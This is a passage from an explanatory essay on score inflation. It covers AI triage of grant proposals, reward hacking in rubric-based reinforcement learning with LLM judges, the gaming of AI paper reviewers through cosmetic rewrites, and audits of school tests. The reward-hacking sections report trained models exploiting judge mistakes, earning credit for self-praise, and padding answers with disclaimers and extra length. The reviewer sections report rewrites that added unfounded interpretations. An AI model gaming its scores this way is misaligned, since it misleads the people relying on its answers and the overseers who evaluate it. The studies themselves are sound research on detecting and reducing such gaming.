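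Limits on applications also have hazards, which Salmon takes from UKRI's earlier review of peer review. When a funder accepts only one proposal from each university, the university has to choose among its own researchers, and it may be less experienced at selection than the funder. Its committee may also be reading proposals tailored with the same chatbots. Larger grants reduce the number of competitions but raise the stakes of each one, which by Campbell's law should increase the pressure to game it. If UKRI publishes the weights it gives to its criteria, applicants will know exactly how much each criterion counts.

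UKRI is starting cautiously with AI assessment. It will first compare an AI system's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. This can show whether the conclusions match the decisions, but not whether either were right. As with ETS's essay-scoring program, the match may not last once applicants tailor their writing to the system.

### CRANE's rejected proposals

A smaller funder, CRANE, had already gone further. CRANE is a network of British cybersecurity researchers that UKRI funds through its engineering and physical sciences council. In June 2026, CRANE (2026) invited proposals for pilot projects, offering up to £50,000 each from a total of about £580,000. Each member could lead only one proposal.

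The call set out seven criteria, including research quality, value for money and the importance of the security threat. Several depend on what applicants write. One requires them to explain the security problem and why it matters, and another to identify credible outputs and a plausible route to further research or practical use. CRANE allowed applicants to use AI, provided they took responsibility for the content.

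CRANE also warned that it might use AI in the "initial assessment" of proposals. It said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would make the final ranking. An applicant could easily have taken this to mean that a person would read every proposal. According to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), AI rejected half of them before anyone had read them. The panel could still rank the rest, so CRANE arguably kept to the wording of its call.

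Academics objected, and within two weeks CRANE agreed to review all the applications again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026). One topic in the call was how to keep meaningful human control over decisions that people make with AI.

The objections do not establish that the AI chose badly, since there were many more good proposals than grants and a human panel would also have rejected most of the good ones. But the panel saw only the proposals that the AI passed, so it could catch one that had fooled the AI but not one that the AI had wrongly rejected. CRANE could use the second review to find out how often wrongful rejections occurred, by counting how many of the proposals that people now choose to fund came from the half that the AI had rejected.

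## What does an AI system do when it is optimized against a rubric?

AI developers can train a model on mathematics by checking its final answers against an answer key. No such key exists for open-ended questions, such as what someone with a sudden severe headache should do, so developers often use rubrics instead. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question. An LLM judge, meaning a second language model that scores text, then decides whether each answer meets each criterion in that question's rubric. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge credits:

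reward = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each g is 1 if the judge credits the criterion and 0 if it does not. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for naming the right diagnosis, 3 for calling it an emergency and 1 for mentioning the usual treatment. An answer that gives the diagnosis and treatment but misses the emergency earns 4 of the 7 points, a reward of 0.57. The training program then adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely, and repeats this for hundreds of steps.

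The reward is a proxy score, a number that training optimizes in place of the quality it represents. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises this score while the quality stays the same or gets worse. Researchers can study reward hacking far more closely than score inflation in schools, because they can train copies of one model that differ only in their judge and then re-mark answers from every stage of training. To study score inflation, Koretz and his colleagues had to persuade a school district to let them give even one second test.

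### When the judge makes mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed experiment, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. In each subject, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded one copy, and a stronger, more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded another.

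As an audit, the researchers had a panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's marks had no influence on training. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

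Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the model's progress was false using an exploitation rate. They took the criteria that the judge credited at one point in training but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40%. Counting only new credits excludes mistakes the judge was already making. The measure is conservative because one panel member's approval is enough for a credit to pass.

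The table adds scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score before training | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293 (step 200) | 0.319 (step 350) |
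| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Some of the improvement under the weak judge was real. The panel's average score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. A developer who watched only the training score would have had no reason to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same divergence with a different pair of judges, where the stronger judge's score peaked near step 240. Larger models had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with models two and four times the size, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

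The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. One criterion in the study's rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). A judge could wrongly credit it in any of these ways:

- **Accepting part of a requirement.** The answer compares plasma with red cells but never mentions hemodilution. Mistakes of this kind made up 36% of the total.
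- **Treating something implied as stated.** The answer mentions thinner blood, and the judge assumes the writer knew why. These made up 35%.
- **Matching too loosely.** The answer says only that blood volume changes in pregnancy, which is the right topic but not the required claim. These made up 29%.

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical and hardly changed during training. A better judge therefore makes the same kinds of mistakes less often. Human markers in a hurry presumably make the same kinds too.

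Judges can also give credit for text irrelevant to the question. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training earned points by claiming that its answer was correct. After the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each content criterion, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric is incomplete. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

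The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The most likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly listed things to reward and seldom things to penalize. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or other undesirable content. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list ten facts that belong in an answer about headaches, but not every way an answer could mislead someone.

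During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43% for content to include but fell slightly, from 52% to 50%, for content to avoid. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, from 26% to 60%. A model can add "consult a doctor" to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine. The model's answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The judges were instructed to rate factual correctness by the number of false claims, so an answer with five or more received the lowest rating, however many true claims it also contained. This rating fell because the trained model wrote much longer answers. When it met more of the criteria for including something, its answers contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false stayed about the same. The additional false claims still matter, because the extra true ones don't help a patient who acts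 on a false one.

The instructions also told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That nearly describes the difference between the two models, so judges with other instructions might have preferred the original by a smaller margin. Rubric-free judges also have biases. Still, the ratings for conciseness and relevance fell substantially, and all three judges agreed on the direction.

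A better training judge also reduced this problem. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Running a panel of three expensive models throughout training is often impractical. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper check, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the model in training. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same answers with and without the rubric:

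gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The averages are taken over tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. If training teaches the model to write such answers without seeing the rubric, the average without the rubric rises and the gap moves toward zero.

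In the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's score peaked. A developer could have used the gap, but not the training score, to decide when to stop.

But the check compares the model with its own rubric-following answers, so it cannot detect what the rubric omits. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, while the judges without rubrics came to prefer the original model.

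The experiment has other limits. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The panel also consists of AI models, which may share blind spots with the training judges, although on a separate set of answers its members agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders usually agree with one another. The link between one-sided rubrics and bloated answers is a correlation. Retraining the model with more weight on avoiding errors would test it directly, and Mahmoud and colleagues name this as a next step.

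### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

training score = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

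Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. For each task, they tested bonuses for four planted features: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format. They recorded the bonus separately from the task score, so they could see when the model began to raise its bonus at the expense of the task.

This happened in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been so rare in the model's answers that training hardly ever rewarded it. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means successful answers had the planted feature more often than unsuccessful ones. The last column gives scores on a separate benchmark for each task. The untrained model scored 31.7 for instructions and 42.8 for health, and a model trained without the bonus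 scored 33.3 and 47.4.

| Task and planted feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions: particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health: phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health: particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

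Within each task, the model learned to exploit a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. This makes sense because training reinforces everything about a high-scoring answer, including features that did not raise its score. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the model took much longer to start exploiting it, but self-praise then did the most damage in both tasks. With only six runs, this evidence is suggestive, but a developer who sees no hacking after 400 steps cannot assume the judge is safe.

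Shortcuts spread faster when the model could produce them more easily. The format shortcut spread much more slowly than the rest. When asked directly, the model could write in the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

A single hacked answer often looks normal. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compared early and late answers in the training logs, without access to the hidden bonus. It detected the hacking in all six runs, while monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three.

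### Do better rubrics help?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that better rubrics can reduce reward hacking, provided they distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones. Their argument starts from a standard result about this kind of training:

likelihood of an answer after training ∝ original likelihood × e^(reward ÷ β)

The constant β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer with a reward of 1.0 over one with a reward of 0.5 by about 148. Training with a small β therefore favors answers near the top of the scale, so mistakes in ranking poor answers hardly matter. But if the rubric misranks the best answers, training pushes the model toward the wrong ones.

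Zhang and colleagues therefore had an AI model improve each rubric by comparing two strong answers. In one medical example, two answers had tied, but only one called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, so the model added a criterion for that. It repeated the process with the two highest-scoring answers from a larger pool.

Training with refined rubrics produced better models. In health, the trained model beat a stronger reference model on 34.4% of questions, compared with 21.7% when trained with the initial rubrics. In finance, the figures were 49.6% and 37.2%. During longer training, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

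One reason may be that the refined rubrics were still poor at their intended task. Given two good answers, the initial rubrics picked the better one 40% of the time, and the refined ones 48% or 49%. Ties counted as failures, so comparing these figures with 50% makes the rubrics look worse than they were. The same AI model wrote the rubrics and judged the head-to-head comparisons, which could have favored rubrics that matched its own preferences. Scores also rose on benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, which somewhat eases this concern.

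These refinements may not fix the one-sidedness that Mahmoud and colleagues found. In health, the most common change (16.7% of the total) was to require answers to state or justify something explicitly. Only 6.6% of changes introduced penalties or prohibitions. A rubric that mainly adds things to mention could make answers even longer. *RubricArmor* (2026) similarly tries to repair rubric defects before training.

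### Revising a text until its score rises

An AI system can optimize against a judge without any training. The simplest way is to write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this can produce the same pattern, with true quality rising at first and then falling as selection gets stronger. The system can also revise one text repeatedly in response to a judge's comments, which is closer to what an applicant might do.

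*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), an early study of such revision, used 23 college application essays and a rubric covering conventions, depth, details and style. One copy of a language model scored and commented on each essay, another copy rewrote it, and they did this five times. Human readers with humanities backgrounds separately scored the essays using the same rubric.

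With GPT-3.5, the AI judge's scores rose well above the human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed only on conventions (grammar and punctuation), where both rose steadily. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human readers' scores were rising by the end.

Much of the inflation depended on what the judge had seen. A copy of GPT-3.5 that read each essay alone gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the writer and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. Both models are now old, but the result suggests that showing an AI judge only the final version of revised work is a simple precaution.

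More recent studies have applied the idea to scientific papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave an AI model 60 conference papers with AI-written reviews and told it to rewrite the papers. Each rewrite cost about $0.25 and, on average, raised the AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. The model added no experiments. It mostly changed the style, adding hedges such as "typically" and emphatic words such as "robust". It also added interpretations, some of which had no basis in the results. The rewritten papers were more alike than the originals.

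In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) tested a larger set of 984 papers, putting each through ten rounds of review and editing. They also had the AI reviewer rescore unedited papers to see how much its scores varied by chance.

| Instructions to the editing model | Score rose | Score fell |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 27% | 28% |
| Prompt adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 25% |
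| Cosmetic edits only | 36% | 22% |
| Anything that helps, including invented evidence | 36% | 28% |

More than a third of the papers scored higher after cosmetic editing, but the first row shows that 27% would have scored higher anyway. Cosmetic editing itself had a small effect, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the prompt adapted from Baumann and colleagues had no clear effect. Allowing the editing model to invent evidence did not help more, perhaps because the model rarely did so or because its additions contradicted the rest of the paper. So tailoring a paper to an AI reviewer can work, but less reliably than the average gain of 0.45 suggests.

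Neither study had people review the papers again, so some of the edits may have been real improvements. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Its system revised rejected papers in response to reviews, and an AI reviewer that played no part in the revision also scored the later versions higher. The system is therefore less likely to have merely exploited one reviewer's quirks, though two AI reviewers may share them.

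In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model's medical answers earned 0.25 from the panel without the rubric and 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions. The higher score was about twice the best that training under the weak judge achieved without showing the model the rubric. This is partly because those rubrics contain the facts that a good answer needs, so the model had something like an answer key. A grant rubric that asks for "a clear method" reveals much less. Nobody judged the answers by any standard other than the rubric, so they may have been better, worse or just longer.

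### How far the comparison with schools goes

The judge's mistakes allow something like coaching. A model that praises itself, or mentions the right topic without making the required claim, exploits a detail of the scoring, as students do when they add arbitrary paragraph breaks. Gaps in the rubric lead to something more like reallocation. The trained model covered more of what the rubric counted and did worse on qualities it barely counted, as the student in the 40-skill example gained three tested skills and lost three others.

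But that student lost skills because her teacher had limited time. The model had no such limit, and its answers became less concise because it could add another paragraph with almost no effort. A word limit might therefore improve AI-written submissions more than it could improve school lessons, although a model could still use its words for whatever scores best.

The model also learned differently from a grant applicant, who can read the rubric but may get only one score a year. During training it saw its scores but never the rubrics. Each question had its own rubric, so the model could improve only by learning what rubrics usually reward. It could do this because five passes through the medical questions, with 16 answers to each, gave it about a million scored answers. Its habits then carried over to HealthBench, a set of questions it had not trained on, where its answers became two-thirds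 longer.

Teachers can resist a bad test because they also care about things it doesn't measure, and some of Vermont's teachers worried about the problem solving that their rubric missed. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, only a small penalty for moving too far from the original model counteracted the reward. The results are therefore better evidence of what strong optimization against a rubric can do than of how much human applicants will tailor their submissions to one.

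When a funder scores proposals with a widely available AI system, an applicant's position is closer to that of a model being optimized against a rubric, because she can run a similar system on her drafts as often as she likes. She may not need the same system the funder uses. When Baumann and colleagues had OpenAI's models rewrite papers, scores from Anthropic's Claude also rose, though usually by less than scores from OpenAI's models.

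## How can an evaluator find out that its scores are inflated?

An evaluator can check its scores for inflation by comparing them with an audit measure. Koretz's team did this in 1990 when it gave third graders in an urban district the district's old test. AI researchers do the same when they re-mark a model's answers with judges not used in training. But a gap between the two measures is evidence of inflation only if the comparison is fair.

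### What makes an audit fair

The audit must cover the same domain as the main measure, and people often disagree about what that domain is. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe a panel that met soon after the No Child Left Behind Act to decide how to check state scores against NAEP, the federal test. The panel concluded that any growth on NAEP should be enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differed in format, difficulty and other ways. Koretz and Béguin reply that format is usually irrelevant to what people want to know. If children can add fractions only in multiple-choice questions, their lower scores in another format are evidence of inflation. A difference in content can be a better reason to accept smaller gains on the audit, for example if it includes a topic that the state teaches a year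 later. An evaluator should therefore write down what its scores are meant to show before it chooses an audit.

People also need to try equally hard on both measures, or at least their effort shouldn't drop from one year to the next. Koretz and Béguin knew of one high school trial in which most students left the difficult open-ended questions blank.

Finally, the audit must be one that nobody has prepared for. NAEP's tight security helps prevent preparation, but *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* (Thiessen, Magda and Ho, 2008) cites a 1998 warning that states would learn to raise their NAEP scores once they needed to. If officials reward people for doing well on an audit, it becomes another target.

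### Putting the audit inside the test

Koretz and Béguin propose mixing audit questions into the real test, a design they call a self-monitoring assessment. Students take both parts on the same day and have the same reason to try on each. The test's developers look through old papers, scoring rubrics and test-preparation books for patterns that teachers could exploit, then write questions that avoid those patterns. Some cover content the test has neglected, and others cover familiar content in a new style. If every graph on past tests showed a line sloping upward, an audit question could use one that slopes downward.

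Suppose that in a test's first year, students answer 60% of the ordinary questions and 50% of the audit questions correctly. Two years later, they answer 75% and 54%. The original 10-point gap existed only because the audit questions were harder. The gap has since grown to 21 points, which suggests that most of the gain on the ordinary questions came from preparation for the test.

This calculation requires audit questions from the first year, when the developers do not yet know which patterns teachers will exploit. If they wait until the third year, they can write better audit questions, but they will see only the 75% and the 54% and will not know how large the gap was in the first year. They cannot recover that first-year gap from the test's own scale either. Testing programs usually put different years on one scale by repeating some questions. If teachers have coached students on similar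 questions, the program treats the better answers as real progress and builds the inflation into its scale.

The developers can still compare schools. If the gap is 25 points in schools that drill heavily for the test and 15 points in others, the difference is informative even though nobody knows the original gap. They can also give both sets of questions to students elsewhere who have not prepared for the test, but those students may not try hard, and their schools have little to gain by taking part.

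Koretz and Béguin consider making the whole test unpredictable impractical because it would take extra writing and make years difficult to compare.

### Trials in New York

New York let researchers try audit questions in its mathematics tests. The state's scores were already known to be inflated. In the first three years of its eighth-grade test, the average had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP average did over a four-year period that included them. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, therefore tested whether the audit questions could detect inflation and did not try to measure how much there was.

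The researchers ran three studies, each in three grades. They lined up several years of questions under each state standard to find patterns. An audit question on the Pythagorean theorem could allow a calculator and have an answer that is not a whole number, to catch students who had only memorized the 3:4:5 triangle.

| Study | Audit questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A | Six, placed in a separate trial of new questions | Small samples of students, who may not have tried hard |
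| B | At most four per student, placed in the real test | Very few questions |
| C | Questions on standards that the state had not tested before | The researchers did not choose the questions |

New York's tests had been running for years, so the researchers had no original gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions to compare with. They looked instead at which students had the largest gaps. Earlier research had found that teachers concentrate on students just below the passing mark, and that these students make unusual progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones. In many of the trials, the gap was related to having scored just below the mark the year before, or to poverty in the school, but other trials found no such relationship.

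The studies may have failed to find inflation because their weaknesses made it hard to detect. But the method sometimes missed inflation that was severe and already documented, so finding nothing in a similar audit should give an evaluator little reassurance.

The trials were part of a wider project on score inflation, for which the US government awarded $1,564,713 over five years, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*. Adding a few questions to an existing test should cost much less than this research project.

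### England's National Reference Test

England audits its exam grades every year with a separate test. Students take exams called GCSEs at about 16, graded from 9 (the highest) down to 1. Since 2017, a sample of them has also taken the National Reference Test, in English or mathematics, a few months before their GCSEs. As Burge and Benson (2026) explain in *National Reference Test results digest 2026*, each student spends an hour on one of eight booklets. Some questions appear in more than one booklet and in more than one year, so the researchers can put all the students' results on one scale.

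In 2026, 6,899 students in 350 schools completed the mathematics test, 82% of those selected. The target is to estimate the share of students at each key grade to within 1.5 percentage points.

| Share of students at or above the grade | 2017 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 7 | 19.9% | 22.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 70.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
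| English, grade 7 | 16.8% | 16.7% | 17.5% | 17.6% |
| English, grade 4 | 69.9% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

Ofqual, the exam regulator, uses these results to decide whether real learning justifies a change in grades. Its *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026) concluded that stronger students had improved at mathematics, so Ofqual required exam boards to set the boundaries for grades 5 to 9 lower than they otherwise would have. It made no change in English, where it saw no clear and sustained trend.

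The evidence for the two decisions differs less than this suggests. The mathematics gain had disappeared by 2023 before it returned. Scores also tend to dip in the first year of a new exam, so starting from 2017 makes the gain look larger, and the rise since 2019 is small enough to be due to chance. In English, the share of students at grade 4 has been below its 2017 level in every later year. Ofqual had reason to be cautious because students in 2026 reported trying less hard than those in 2017. It estimated that lower motivation might explain part of the English decline but not most of it, and could not explain the gain in mathematics.

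Small details can also distort the results of an audit that runs for years. In 2026, Burge and Benson's team stopped using two English questions to link results across years. Markers had applied a different standard to one, and recent news may have affected students' answers to the other.

### Comparing gains on two scales

The National Reference Test tracks one scale over time. Most evaluators will have to compare a gain on their own scale with a gain on a different one, such as five points on a 100-point rubric and two points on a 20-point audit. They cannot subtract one gain from the other because the units are different.

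Converting both sets of scores to pass rates does not solve the problem, because the change in the pass rate depends on the pass mark. Thiessen and colleagues simulated two years of scores on one test. The share of students above 500 rose from 63% to 84%, the share above 700 stayed at 26%, and the share above 800 fell from 5% to 2%. Averages depend on how the test's makers spaced the scale, and stretching one part of it can turn a gain into a loss.

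Andrew Ho's solution uses only the order of the scores. Let P be the chance that a randomly chosen score from the later year is higher than a randomly chosen one from the earlier year. If nothing has changed, P is 0.50. The size of the gain is then:

effect = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The √2 appears because the difference between two random scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score.

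Suppose P is 0.60 on the main test and 0.52 on the audit. The main gain is √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.60), or about 0.36 standard deviations, and the audit gain is √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.52), or about 0.07. About a fifth of the gain carried over to the audit. Under the NAEP panel's rule that any growth is enough, this audit would have confirmed the scores.

Thiessen and colleagues applied the method to state tests and NAEP. From 2003 to 2007, state scores rose by an average of 0.21 standard deviations and NAEP scores by 0.09, so a little over two-fifths of the gain carried over. The gaps between state and NAEP gains were unstable for particular states and grades. Those that were large from 2003 to 2005 were, if anything, slightly smaller than average from 2005 to 2007. Errors in the 2005 scores could have caused some of this, since they would push the gaps for the two periods in opposite directions, but the instability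 is still a good reason not to judge anyone on a single comparison.

Random error makes a gain look smaller, and the method does not correct for this. If the main scores have a reliability of 0.80 and the audit scores only 0.40, a completely real gain of 0.36 will show up on the audit as about 0.25. An evaluator should compare the audit result with that figure, and the 0.07 in the example is still far below it.

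### An audit for a grant round or a prize

A funder can keep old proposals and score them again, whereas a school system can't give a new test to the third graders of 1986. Reviewers can mark proposals from 2021 and 2026 side by side, using criteria that the funder wrote after both rounds had closed. This gives the funder the starting point that the New York researchers lacked.

Each year, the funder would draw a random sample of proposals from the current round and another from an early round, ideally one held before it published its rubric or before applicants had chatbots. It would remove the dates and mix the proposals together. One reviewer would score each proposal on the published criteria and a different reviewer would score it on unpublished criteria, because someone who has just given high marks on one list may be generous on the other. The unpublished criteria would not affect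 who wins, so applicants would have no reason to tailor their proposals to them.

As in a self-monitoring assessment, some of these criteria could cover neglected content, such as whether the applicant names a result that would make her abandon the idea. Others could assess a published criterion in a different way. If the rubric gives points for listing risks, the audit reviewer could judge whether the list includes the risk most likely to make this project fail.

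The next table estimates how many proposals the funder would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the gains on the published and unpublished criteria. It assumes that the two reviewers' marks have a correlation of 0.25 and that each review takes an hour.

| Gap, in standard deviations | Proposals from each round | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 380 |
| 0.29 (0.36 minus 0.07, as above) | 280 | 1,120 |
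| 0.20 | 590 | 2,360 |
| 0.05 (typical of state tests every two years) | 9,400 | 37,600 |

Detecting the gap of 0.29 would cost £56,000 at £50 an hour. This is nearly a tenth of the £580,000 that CRANE offered to cybersecurity researchers, but only about 0.1% of a £50 million program. Few funders receive enough proposals to detect a gap of 0.05, so inflation that builds slowly would go unnoticed for years.

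Marking documents again cannot reveal whether applicants understand what they submitted, and a chatbot that makes every proposal clearer may also raise marks on criteria it was not given. The funder could therefore interview a random sample of applicants about their choices, mark the interviews, and compare those marks with the written scores. UKRI plans similar interviews, but for higher-risk awards, so they will not show how well written scores work in general. Sixty interviews would take about 180 hours of interviewer time if two interviewers each spent an hour reading and half an hour talking on each applicant. The result would still be rough, since with an observed correlation of 0.4 between interview and written marks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.59.

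The most convincing check is whether high-scoring proposals lead to better work, but it is also the slowest. To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between scores and results, a funder needs about 194 finished projects. A funder that makes 60 awards a year would need more than three years to make that many, plus the years it takes to complete the research. It would also see results only for winners, whose scores are all fairly high. Giving a few grants at random to proposals below the funding line would add results for lower scores, at the risk of paying for some weak projects.

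None of these checks will catch a quality that the funder forgot to include in its idea of good research. The first check also gives only an average, so the funder could not use it to accuse a particular applicant of gaming the rubric.

Koretz and Béguin also point out a political obstacle to auditing scores. In school testing, everyone from teachers to state officials wants scores to rise, and an audit can only leave the reported gains unchanged or make them look smaller. They suggest changing the policy or bringing in an independent body with no stake in the results. England has such an arrangement. The exam boards set the grade boundaries, but Ofqual commissions the audit from a separate research foundation. A funder that reports rising proposal quality as a success would also do better to have someone else choose the unpublished criteria and publish the results.

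## Does hiding the criteria help?

An evaluator can hide the criteria from applicants, or their weights, the score needed to win, or who or what does the judging. The argument for secrecy dates back to at least 1830, when the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted civil service candidates not to know which part of their field an examination would cover, so that they would have to prepare for all of it. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes him alongside a 2004 proposal to make the assessment of English hospitals less predictable. The proposal compared this to an unseen exam, for which the safest preparation is to cover the whole syllabus.

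### When secrecy broadens people's effort

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares testing students with catching speeding drivers. If drivers know where the police are, they slow down on those roads and speed on the others. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, or they may decide the risk of a fine is too small to matter and not slow down at all.

The same choice arises in the earlier example, where a test covers ten of a domain's 40 skills. Suppose a student earns a reward of 12 for each tested skill she has mastered. If the ten skills are secret, each of the 40 has a one in four chance of being tested, so learning it is worth only 3 on average.

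| Cost of learning one skill | Skills learned if the ten are announced | Skills learned if the ten are secret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

Secrecy therefore works well for people who learn easily, while those who find learning hard need to know exactly what the test requires.

A student who doesn't know which skills an exam will test has to learn each one, but a grant applicant can, with little effort, have a chatbot write a paragraph on each of 40 qualities without having any of them. She can also guess most hidden criteria, since nearly every funder wants an important question and a sound method. A page limit makes it harder to cover every guess, because each paragraph takes space from another.

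A less secretive option is to publish the criteria but hide their weights. U.S. News publishes the weights behind its law school rankings. In 2013 these included 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' success in finding jobs. Ederer and colleagues cite evidence that some schools cut their number of full-time students to raise median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates.

In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks and knows which one is easier for her, but her employer does not. The employer wants her to balance the two. If she knows how much each task counts, she concentrates too much on the easier one. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random which task will count for more.

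Suppose an applicant has ten hours to improve a proposal. Each hour adds either 1.1 points to her importance score or 1 point to her method score. The funder will toss a coin to decide which criterion gets 70% of the weight and which gets 30%. If she spends all ten hours on importance, her weighted score rises by either 7.7 or 3.3 points. If she splits her time equally, it rises by either 5.35 or 5.15. The first plan has the higher average, 5.5 against 5.25, but someone who dislikes risk will prefer the second.

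Ederer and colleagues show that hidden weights can work better than any published ones when workers strongly dislike risk and find one task only slightly easier than the other. Hidden weights do worse if workers hardly mind risk, or if the employer has little need for workers to balance their effort between the tasks. The employer also has to pay workers more to accept the uncertainty.

Hiding the weights may have the opposite effect in competitions with few winners. If the applicant needs to gain six points to win, spending all her time on importance gives her a 50% chance, while splitting her time gives her none. Hidden weights then encourage her to gamble on one criterion. Hiding the weights is more promising for regular assessments, such as those of hospitals, where a bad result has serious consequences and a middling one is acceptable. It does little against a chatbot that can improve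 the wording under both criteria at once.

### When secrecy misdirects good applicants

Secrecy can also make an evaluator's own decisions less accurate. In the earlier example of the school that counts books at home, a cutoff of 150 books admitted families that already had at least 50, because each family would buy up to 100 more.

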